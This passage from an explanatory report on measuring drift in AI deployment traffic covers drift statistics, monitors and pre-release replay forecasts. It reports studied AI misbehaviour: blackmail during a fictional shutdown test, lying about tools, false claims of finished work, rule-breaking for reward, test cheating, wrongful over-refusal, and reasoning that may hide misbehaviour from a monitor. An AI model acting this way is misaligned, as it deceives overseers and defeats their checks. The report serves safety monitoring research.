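which grows as P puts weight on clusters that are rare under Q, and becomes infinite if P has anything in a cluster where Q has nothing. To avoid infinities, MAUVE compares each distribution with mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for every λ between 0 and 1. Each mixture gives one point on a graph,

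( exp[−c · KL(Q|R)], exp[−c · KL(P|R)] ),

where c is a scaling constant. The points form a curve, and the score is the area under it. A score of 1 means that the two distributions are identical, and a score near 0 means that they hardly overlap, so MAUVE falls as drift grows. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, have since applied it to real chat prompts.

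The curve's two coordinates matter differently for safety. The first is low when live traffic contains things rare in the reference, which weakens a coverage claim. The second is low when the reference contains things rare in live traffic, which may only mean that testers covered requests users rarely make. The MAUVE score combines the two, so the curve is more useful for checking coverage.

Even on one set of embeddings, the choice of statistic can determine whether drift appears. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) studied code reviewers' comments from ten successive periods. The comments' average distance from the centre of the first period rose only from 0.677 to 0.686, which is within the range of chance. But some topics became more common and others less. When the comments were sorted into eight clusters, the clusters' shares changed by an amount that chance would produce less than once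 in a million tries.

### Learning what no drift looks like

Two samples from the same source always differ a little, so a score needs a baseline. The simplest way to get one is to split the reference at random into two halves and compare them. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation for a library of data-checking tools, describes a detector that does this before it receives any live data. It trains classifiers to tell the halves apart, records how well they score when there is no real difference, and sets its threshold two standard deviations above the average score.

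A permutation test uses the same idea. An engineer pools the reference and the live sample, shuffles the labels and recomputes the score, perhaps 2,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled scores that are at least as large as the original score.

The code-review study shows how much the baseline matters. The centre of each reviewer's later comments lay on average 0.444 from the centre of their earlier ones. Shuffling the comments still gave a distance of 0.330. The reviewers' style did change, but about three quarters of the measured distance would have been there without that change.

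Seldon recommends training a detector on data separate from its reference data. Otherwise the detector may learn quirks of the reference examples and treat new inputs from the same source as different.

Comparing two random halves of the reference shows only sampling noise. If the reference covers a month of traffic, both halves contain the same Mondays and school holidays, so they will look more alike than two ordinary weeks do. When the reference is early traffic, comparing one week of it with another gives a more realistic baseline.

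Random halves help even less with the evaluation and red-team sets. On the first day, live traffic was already 75 points from the evaluation set and 90 from the red-team set, so any threshold based on two matching halves would trigger a permanent alarm. The company could instead record the first day's distance and watch for departures from it. It would then be checking whether traffic has changed since release, and a distance from the evaluation set can miss such a change, as the coding shift showed.

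### When the score reaches its ceiling

When a reference and live traffic have nothing in common, every kind of live input is more frequent in traffic than in the reference, and shifts among those kinds can't change the total excess. Total variation distance stays at 100 points, and the best classifier for telling the two apart stays at 100% accuracy. At this point, called saturation, the score moves only if people start sending inputs that resemble the reference, however much traffic changes otherwise.

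Bischoff and colleagues fitted two statistical models to images of the handwritten digit 1. One model's images looked clearly more like real digits, but a classifier could tell either model's images from real ones with 100% accuracy, so the score did not show which model was better. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Gupta and colleagues use to compare cluster shares, also has a ceiling. It equals log 2 whenever two distributions have no overlap, however close or far apart they are (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

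A classifier's accuracy can saturate on text more easily than the example suggests, because the classifier may use any difference it finds. If every prompt in an evaluation set follows the same template, the classifier can separate the set from live traffic by the template alone, and its accuracy will stay near 100% whether people are asking about recipes or nerve agents. Many small differences can together have the same effect. If two samples differed by a quarter of a standard deviation in each of the 768 numbers in a BERT embedding, and those numbers were independent and normally distributed, the best classifier would be right 99.97% of the time.

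Finding out what changed also becomes harder. Lu and colleagues' method has a second stage that looks for the regions where two samples differ, but it stops if the samples are too easy to separate. In their test on synthetic data, a classifier separated the samples they classed as "too different" with only 64.9% accuracy. That is about the same as the 65% for post-training data at the start of the example, before anything had changed. Their threshold may not suit chat traffic, but it suggests that a reference can become uninformative well before classifier accuracy reaches 100%.

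A developer can try to correct for a distant reference by reweighting the test results to match live traffic, but this requires knowing how much more common each input is in one distribution than in the other. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that classifiers often estimate this ratio very inaccurately when the distributions are far apart, and that exponentially more data reduced the error only linearly. Sorting inputs into a few known kinds, as in the example, avoids this problem, provided that the failure rate within each kind is the same in testing and in use.

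Some measures do not saturate in this way. The Wasserstein distance, for example, measures how far the points of one sample must move to match the other, so it keeps changing even when the samples no longer overlap. It would show that live traffic had moved closer to the evaluation set, but distance in an embedding does not measure harm.

### Broad and narrow monitors

Counting attacks would have revealed the attack shift, since 1,000 conversations would be expected to contain about 1 attack before it and 10 after. But chance alone would produce a distance of about 1.8 points between two samples of that size when measured across all four kinds of input, which is twice the size of the shift.

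*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between sensitivity and breadth. A monitor built for one expected change finds it quickly but may miss others, while a broad monitor can respond to more kinds of change, but more weakly to each.

Their solution is a monitor that revises its guess as data arrive. At each step, the monitor bets on a specific change, for instance that messages now mention medication more often. It wins if the next message shows more of that feature than the average message in a stored calibration sample, and loses if it shows less. If traffic has not changed, the monitor should gain almost nothing on average, whatever it bets on. Steadily growing winnings are therefore evidence of a shift, and the monitor raises an alarm when they pass a threshold.

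One version learns its bets from embeddings, and another uses a language model to propose differences, stated in words. On three real datasets, including one from a clinical AI scribe (software that writes up medical visits), adaptive monitors raised alarms sooner than fixed ones at the same false-alarm rate. The language-model version was fastest when the real shift was narrow and easy to describe. A rise in attacks might be such a shift, if the language model can recognise attacks.

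Zhou and colleagues found that a calibration sample of 30 examples was enough to control false alarms. But those examples must come from the same distribution as the traffic before the change, and only one of the company's four samples, the early traffic, meets that condition.

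## What does comparison with early-deployment traffic show?

A comparison with early-deployment traffic shows whether people now use a system differently than they did in an earlier period. The reference and live traffic are the same kind of data, so the drift score starts near zero and has plenty of room to rise. The comparison does not show whether the earlier use was safe or whether anyone had tested the system on that kind of use.

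A sample of the preceding model's traffic is available before release, when it can still inform the developer's decision. A sample from the new model's first weeks comes too late for that, but it includes whatever people do differently because the model is new. For example, if the new model can build a working spreadsheet and the old one couldn't, people will ask for spreadsheets, and the old traffic will contain few such requests.

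### Choosing the window

A long window averages out the effects of weekdays, school terms and news events, and it includes more rare uses. A short, recent window is probably closer to the traffic the model will receive next. Williams and colleagues used long windows in their study at OpenAI, up to three months for one model. They later suspected that the most recent traffic would have worked better, since failure rates changed considerably even while the same model was deployed.

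The start date matters too, because the first users of a system may not resemble the later ones. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Organisations that a company picks are unlikely to ask for the same things as the public. The first few days after a public launch may also bring in curious people who never return. Williams and colleagues excluded those days by measuring GPT-5.4's behaviour from day 7 to day 21 after release.

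A developer can sometimes correct for unusual early users. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) weight each failure by the ratio of that kind of task's frequency in deployment to its frequency in testing. If medical questions make up 0.5% of a beta test and 5% of later use, each medical failure in the beta test counts ten times. The developer has to know these ratios, and the ratios have to stay below some fixed limit. The method can't correct for a complete absence of medical questions in the beta test, because there would be no medical failures to weight.

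Early traffic can also contain misuse. The assistant in the four-reference example has a ceiling of 30 failures per 100,000 inputs. If the company releases it during a craze for jailbreaks, attacks might make up 1% of the first month's traffic instead of 0.1%. The model then fails 32.4 times per 100,000, so the safety claim is false, but a monitor that uses that month as its reference shows no drift. When the craze passes and attacks fall back to 0.1%, the failure rate drops to 14.5, but the drift score rises by 0.9 points.

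If the company deleted every attack it recognises from the reference, attacks in live traffic would stand out, but the reference would no longer describe real use and would give too low a failure rate. A company that wants both a clean baseline and an accurate failure rate has to keep two samples, one with those attacks removed and one with them left in.

### Traffic the sample leaves out

A developer may not be free to store and read everything its users send. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (a coding agent) and all traffic from the API, which other companies use to build the model into their products. They also had to drop conversations with file attachments because their software couldn't process them, so a sample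 like this would include a typed question about a blood test but not the same question with the lab report attached.

A claim about the whole service can be true or false depending on the excluded traffic. Suppose the company can read 60% of its traffic and finds 14.5 failures per 100,000 there. The overall rate stays under 30 per 100,000 only if the unread 40% has fewer than about 53 failures per 100,000. Monitoring the same 60% every month gives no evidence about the failure rate in the rest.

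The boundary between monitored and unmonitored traffic can also move. Williams and colleagues say that privacy updates could alter the sample, as could new tools, world events and the seasons. If a new consent screen leads many cautious users to opt out, the monitored traffic changes even though nobody has changed what they ask.

Removing personal details from conversations may distort them. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 would present made-up facts as true more often than the preceding model. The company suspected that its de-identification software was producing false positives and might be affecting the two models differently.

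### Failures counted on the same window

Grading the model's answers to early traffic makes that traffic evidence for a safety claim, because the failure rate and the drift score then refer to the same population.

Williams and colleagues produced a baseline of this kind for GPT-5.4. They took about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026 and ran fixed graders over the final answers. Harassing content, for example, appeared in 63.4 of every 100,000 answers, which would be about 440 cases in the sample. With that many cases, chance would shift the rate by only about 6 per 100,000 in either direction. If the company measured drift from those two weeks, it would know the failure rate it was comparing with.

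It would also have to record which safeguards were running. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content without the other layers of protection, and expected the rate in the real product to be lower. A ceiling on the harm that reaches users has to be based on a count taken with every layer in place.

The drawback is that users have already received the 440 harassing answers by the time anyone counts them. Williams and colleagues simulate deployment to try to get a similar count before release.

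### Replaying old conversations through a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from the preceding model's traffic. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a software environment that resembles the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
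4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for grading each one, and count. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast came.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so any earlier replies still come from the old model. The simulation therefore can't show whether users would have reacted differently to the new model's second answer. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

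They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine included inventing tool results, claiming to have finished work the model had not done, and remarking in its reasoning that it was being evaluated.

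The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective, so they deserve less weight.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 category-release pairs, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of 15 or about 7.

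The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. Any forecast that gets the rough order right will therefore correlate strongly. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change from GPT-5.2's rates in deployment.

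Williams and colleagues had registered a formal test against exactly that assumption. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If a forecast gives a failure the probability p, and graders find K failures in N answers, the score is

−[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)],

and lower is better. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so the test gave no support to the claim that simulation forecasts better.

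A few of the categories show why. The figures are failures per 100,000 answers.

| Category | Observed with GPT-5.4 | Simulation forecast | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |

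The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become much more common, but it lost that advantage on fabricated facts, where GPT-5.2's rate was a far more accurate predictor. Because the score gives common failures the most weight, a few rows determine the result. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have been more accurate on average.

A data-entry error also affected the test result. Williams and colleagues had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. With the wrong number, the p-value was 0.20. They reported the correction, although it was unfavorable to their method.

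The simulation did better in categories whose rates changed more. It came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Over all three releases, it predicted the direction of these larger changes 84% of the time, and it also beat forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but nobody can tell before release which categories will have them. A developer therefore has to act on all 20 forecasts, including those that are less accurate than the no-change forecast.

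### Separating a change in conversations from a faulty replay

A forecast of a new model's failure rate can be wrong because people start different conversations with the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by replaying conversations with GPT-5.4 twice, once using openings from GPT-5.2's deployment and once using openings from its own. The model, graders and environment were the same both times, so any difference in the failure rate came from the openings. They then isolated the effect of the environment by comparing the second replay with GPT-5.4's behavior in the real product on its own traffic.

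Comparing the two replays shows how the change in conversations affected one particular model's failure rate, so it measures drift in terms of harm. It also avoids having to choose between describing conversations by topic and by embedding.

By this measure the drift was moderate. GPT-5.2's openings came from December and January, and GPT-5.4's from the two weeks ending 26 March. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The largest actual error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behavior was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to the replay. They suspect the main problem was a sampling pipeline that differed from the product's, and they have since changed the pipeline.

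A factor of 2.5 can still invalidate a safety claim. For example, it would raise a rate of 14.5 to about 36, above a ceiling of 30. The factor also comes from one pair of closely related models, a few months apart, and only from the filtered traffic that the team could read. Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

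Agents make the replay harder because much of their input comes from tools. An agent's next step may depend on the contents of a folder or on whether a server was down. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast. The team therefore used another language model to simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. They gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They then had a judge model try to pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, about what guessing would give.

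If a company stores an agent's early messages but not the state of the code, it can still count topics but can't replay the work to find out whether a newer model would fail more often.

OpenAI has kept using the method. For GPT-5.5, it replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations and estimated that about 56 in every 100,000 turns would contain potentially harassing content. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic gave different rates from those of the real product, so OpenAI called the pipeline "still experimental" and its biases sometimes significant. For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning,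 some of the drop in flags may be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

Employees' coding tasks are also a narrow reference distribution. OpenAI treats results from these tasks as evidence about risk inside the company and says they are a poor direct measure of safety for outside users.

### The rarest failure a sample can reveal

When Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour, they limited the prediction to rates above about 3 per 100,000. To work out that threshold, they assumed that their audit would find any new kind that appeared at least 10 times in the sample, and that no more than 10 new kinds existed. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any kind above the threshold, which allows 0.5% for each of the 10. The threshold is then the smallest rate θ for which

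P(fewer than 10 cases in N conversations) ≤ 0.05 / 10 = 0.005.

A kind of failure that appears 20 times on average has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. With N at about 700,000, θ is therefore about 20 / 700,000, or 0.003%.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. How reassuring this is depends on whether the audit finds everything that appears 10 times. The only evidence that it does is one retrospective test, in which the audit would have caught calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1, in a simulation before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so catching it doesn't show that the audit would detect something subtle that occurred 10 times in 700,000 conversations.

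OpenAI also mentions a lower limit, of about 1 in 200,000 messages, for the behaviours that its experiments could be expected to measure. A grader that checks for a specific failure can flag a single case, and a failure at that rate should appear about once in a sample of 200,000, the size used for the earlier models. The higher limit is for noticing behaviours that nobody had thought to look for.

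A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 7% chance of appearing even once in 700,000. To expect 20 cases, the developer would need 200 million conversations. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce the failure about ten times daily. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely and then correcting for the bias, but this can't reveal a failure that would appear only if the model gained a new ability.

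Rare kinds of failure can also add up. If there were 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in ten million conversations, about 1 in 1,000 conversations would contain one. Li and colleagues study this total for the kinds not yet seen, which is the probability that the next conversation will contain a new kind of failure. Statisticians call it the missing mass. I. J. Good's classic 1953 estimate of it is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If 30 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 10,000 conversations, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is about 0.3%.

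Li and colleagues construct a 95% confidence upper limit on this chance. Like Podkopaev and Ramdas's limits, it stays valid however often the developer checks it. They tested it on SWE-Chat, a public collection of real coding-agent sessions, after a language model had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. That is a loose guarantee, since only about a fifth of the sessions were candidates for containing a failure. The limit also assumes that later use will match the tested use or differ from it by a known amount, so drift of an unknown amount can invalidate it.

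### What outsiders can use

An auditor outside the company usually has neither the early traffic nor the live traffic, and so cannot measure drift between them. The auditor can still replay public conversations through a model and estimate how often it fails. WildChat is a large public source of such conversations. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let them publish the conversations, and collected about a million between April 2023 and May 2024.

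Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's traffic. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time. This is a respectable result for conversations that were two or three years old and came from volunteers.

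A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports larger errors for what looks like the same experiment, mostly because the averages cover different things.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Categories tracked | 20 | 19 |
| Average error, all categories | 2.44 | Not given as an average |
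| Misalignment categories, grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Misalignment categories, grader does not see it | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The 2.44 includes harmful content as well as misalignment, so the figure to compare with 3.6 is 2.5. Sheahan and Carroll attribute such differences to the two additional models. Their list of categories also differs slightly, adding biological risk and leaving out sexual content involving minors and evaluation awareness. In both versions, the forecasts get somewhat worse when the grader can't read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders generally can't read either, though in the paper the difference was not statistically significant.

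A single estimate can be further off than the average error. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat estimates fell within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. To be that confident that a failure occurred fewer than 30 times per 100,000 conversations, an auditor would need an estimate under about 3 per 100,000, or no more than two or three cases in a sample of 100,000.

WildChat did worst on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have completed a task, where the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 across eight misalignment categories that include these six, so the two figures must come from different ways of averaging. It is still plausible that WildChat does worse on agentic categories, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations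 had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The private traffic in this comparison came from ChatGPT, which involves far less agentic work than Codex, so the test is little evidence of how WildChat would do for a coding agent.

SWE-Chat is newer and covers some of what WildChat lacks. After cleaning, Li and colleagues had 5,001 sessions with the conversation, the tool calls and information about the resulting code changes. But the sessions come from public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so they exclude companies' private work. Li and colleagues used the sessions to test a statistical method, and did not compare the failure rates with those of any company's live traffic. SWE-Chat is therefore a more suitable source of agent tasks for an auditor than WildChat, but it is still unknown how accurately it represents live traffic.

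It is also unclear how far these results apply beyond OpenAI. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two tests ranked them almost identically. This shows that the tests agree with each other, but Sheahan and Carroll wonder whether both mainly measure a general difference in quality. Nobody checked the results against the other laboratories' own traffic, and no other laboratory appears to have published a comparison of such forecasts with what its users later encountered. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may well predict OpenAI's traffic better than other laboratories' traffic.

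## What does comparison with post-training data show?

Comparing deployment inputs with post-training data shows whether users are sending the model anything unlike the examples its developer used to train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Even when the inputs are similar, the comparison doesn't show whether that training worked.

The argument for using post-training data as the reference is that a model learns to refuse from a set of prompts far smaller than its pretraining data. If this training works best on inputs similar to those prompts, the developer should trust the model least on the live inputs that are least similar to them. A monitor could find those inputs without anyone grading the model's answers.

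Something like this happened with Anthropic's Claude 4 models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of these models' harmlessness training was chat without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat. But in tests where Claude 4 acted as an agent and faced a fictional shutdown, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training leaves a gap, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about AI.

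A drift monitor might have flagged the gap, but only if it compared deployment with the safety part of the post-training data. Developers also train models to use tools for tasks such as coding, so tool use in deployment could look normal when compared with all of that data.

### How far taught behaviour reaches

One test of whether taught behaviour fades with distance from the training data used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning (further training) on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models on four such datasets, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They then asked the models 822 questions from a public chat site, all of which could plausibly get an evil answer. For each question, they had measured how far the original model's internal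 activations were from the average for the training prompts.

The closer a question was to the training prompts, the more evil the answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before this fine-tuning. But Li and colleagues computed this from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so distance probably predicts the answer to a single question less well. On three of the four datasets, closer questions were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer.

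Distance also failed to predict how the answers changed when the researchers paraphrased the questions or added random tokens (short pieces of text). This is a serious weakness for a safety monitor, since users often reword requests and attackers may add odd strings. A more elaborate measure did better, but fitting it required scores for the fine-tuned model's answers.

Good behaviour can carry over to very different inputs. To stop the blackmail, Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding better explanations of why the AI resisted lowered it to about 3%, and expanding the improved set to about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

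Training on only 3 million tokens of chat in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice gave a similar result. These conversations were less like the tests, because the model was giving advice instead of acting, but the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of alignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone during testing, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

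In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found that training had even broader effects. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and a grader rewards the better ones. The team replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations about health, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. The new model did better than one that received only the usual training on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On one that tests whether a model cheats on impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher means less cheating.

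A coding task is very different from a conversation about health, so a monitor that used those conversations as its reference would have flagged the coding task as one where the training was least likely to help. The task was unfamiliar, but the training still helped. Both studies come from developers testing their own methods, and neither measured how the benefit varied with distance from the training data. They show that good behaviour can extend to distant inputs, but not how often it does.

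### What a set of prompts leaves out

Training on a kind of input is not evidence that a model is safe on it, partly because the prompts don't show what the training rewarded. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models on the same conversations, which covered many subjects. The model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on 7 of 10 evaluations, while the one rewarded for general helpfulness improved significantly on none. A monitor that stored only the prompts would have had the same reference for both models.

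Training can even make a model less safe on the inputs it trains on. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small model on a set of tasks, a quarter of which let it complete more work by breaking a stated rule, such as a limit on its use of an outside service. The reward counted only completed work. By the end of training, the model broke the rule in 97.9% of attempts on one of these tasks. If live traffic had matched the training data exactly, a drift score measured against that data would have been zero, even though the model broke the rule on that task almost every time. Shen designed the tasks to create this conflict, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is in commercial training.

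When Shen also penalised rule-breaking, the model learned to obey limits, including on new kinds of tasks. On 32 tasks in which the required evidence changed partway through, a model trained with the penalty on resource limits finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for a model trained without it.

Another problem with refusals is that a model can learn to refuse without learning to recognise harm. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared training a model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal and with a fixed, unrelated sentence. The model learned both within about 100 training steps and repeated them almost word for word on harmful prompts it had not seen. Since it could give the unrelated sentence as trained without basing it on what the prompts asked, a correct refusal on a new prompt is weak evidence that the model understood why it should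 refuse.

A model may also learn to associate refusal with harmless features of harmful prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how this leads models to refuse innocent requests. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" can signal danger in a safety dataset but are routine in database work. An ordinary database question might therefore be close to the refusal data and look well covered, even though the model wrongly refuses it.

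Even storing the answers along with the prompts would not be enough to predict behaviour. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three models and found that the method, as well as the data, changes how refusal works inside a model. Earlier training also affects behaviour. In an Anthropic experiment, models that had learned from different written specifications of their values then received identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences, and each generalised to the values in its own specification.

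### Does a larger distance mean worse answers?

The LENS study by Seegmiller and Preum tested this reference with real chat prompts from WildChat. They fine-tuned three base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 sets of prompts and the answers OpenAI's models had given. The 81 fine-tuned models answered prompts from a later period, another group of users or another place, in 192 pairings of training and test data. They grouped users by how early they had started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day.

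For each pairing, Seegmiller and Preum also trained a matched model on data that included the test prompts' period, group or place, but not the prompts themselves. GPT-4o then judged whether the original or matched model gave the better answer to each of 100 prompts. The table shows how often the original model lost, won or tied. Lower MAUVE scores mean more drift. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so higher perplexity means more drift.

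| Test prompts from | MAUVE | Perplexity score | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later period | 0.54 | 0.0100 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Another user group | 0.61 | 0.0075 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Another place | 0.05 | 0.0186 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.0086 | – | – | – |

Perplexity stayed fairly close to its random baseline and was slightly below the baseline for user groups. Seegmiller and Preum computed perplexity with the fine-tuned models themselves, and they suspect that the models' vast pretraining data affected the perplexity of the new prompts. If so, measuring drift with perplexity has the same problem as using the web as a reference.

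MAUVE detected all three kinds of change but did not rank them by how much they hurt performance. Drift was smallest between user groups, yet models tested on a different user group lost about twice as often as models tested on a later period. Models trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California had a MAUVE score of 0.54 and lost 77% of comparisons, while changes over time had the same average score but a loss rate of 44%.

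Distance was more useful for comparing changes of the same kind. As the gap in time grew, both drift and losses tended to increase, and the Tokyo models did better in California than the average model did in another place. A developer might therefore use MAUVE to compare one month with another, but a threshold based on those comparisons could miss a damaging change in who the users are.

### Why the loss rates are hard to compare

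The 44% and 87% come from comparisons with different kinds of matched model. For example, if the researchers train a model on prompts from periods 0 to 2 and test it on period 5, they draw the matched model's data from periods 0 to 5. On average, half of that data comes from periods 0 to 2 and only a sixth comes from period 5. For user groups, however, all of the matched model's data comes from the group that wrote the test prompts.

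The matched models in the time comparison therefore had less of an advantage. The original models would probably have lost more often against models trained only on the test period, perhaps enough to explain much of the gap between 44% and 87%. But this can't explain why user groups and places had almost the same loss rate despite very different MAUVE scores, because the matched model had the same kind of advantage in both. The outcome measure may be the problem there, since a model that wins only 1% or 2% of comparisons can hardly do any worse, and further drift would barely change the result.

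Such low win rates are also surprising for models that share a base model and learned from answers by OpenAI's models. Near-identical prompts may be one cause. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but they noticed that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes. A matched model could therefore have trained on near copies of the test prompts, along with good answers to them, which would have made it look better without making the original model any worse. Comparing two models trained on separate random samples would have helped to show whether the procedure itself favoured one side, because the result should be about even.

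The results for places may partly reflect language. The researchers kept only conversations that a classifier had labelled as English, but one of their examples from Paris is in French.

The study also measured the quality of answers, not their safety. GPT-4o judged qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, so an answer could lose simply because the other one was more detailed. The researchers also started from a version of WildChat without the toxic conversations, which removed many of the prompts that would have tested refusals. A loss rate of 87% therefore doesn't mean that 87% of the answers failed, and it doesn't measure how often the model would have helped with something dangerous.

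### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

Another way to measure distance uses the model itself. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and fine-tuning raises the probability of text like the training data. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare the probabilities before and after fine-tuning with the score

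S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x).

A high score means that text x fits the base model better than the fine-tuned one, which suggests that x is unlike the fine-tuning data.

The probability from the fine-tuned model alone would be misleading because it also depends on the text's general plausibility and length, with short texts getting higher probabilities than long ones. Suppose a model has been fine-tuned on legal documents. Before fine-tuning, it gives a long contract a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ and a short question about a song 10⁻²⁰. After fine-tuning, the probabilities are 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10⁻²³, so the song question still has the higher probability. But dividing the probability before fine-tuning by the probability after gives 1,000 for the song question and 10⁻¹⁰ for the contract. The song question's higher ratio correctly marks it as the unfamiliar text. Length and general plausibility affect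 both probabilities, so they largely cancel in the ratio.

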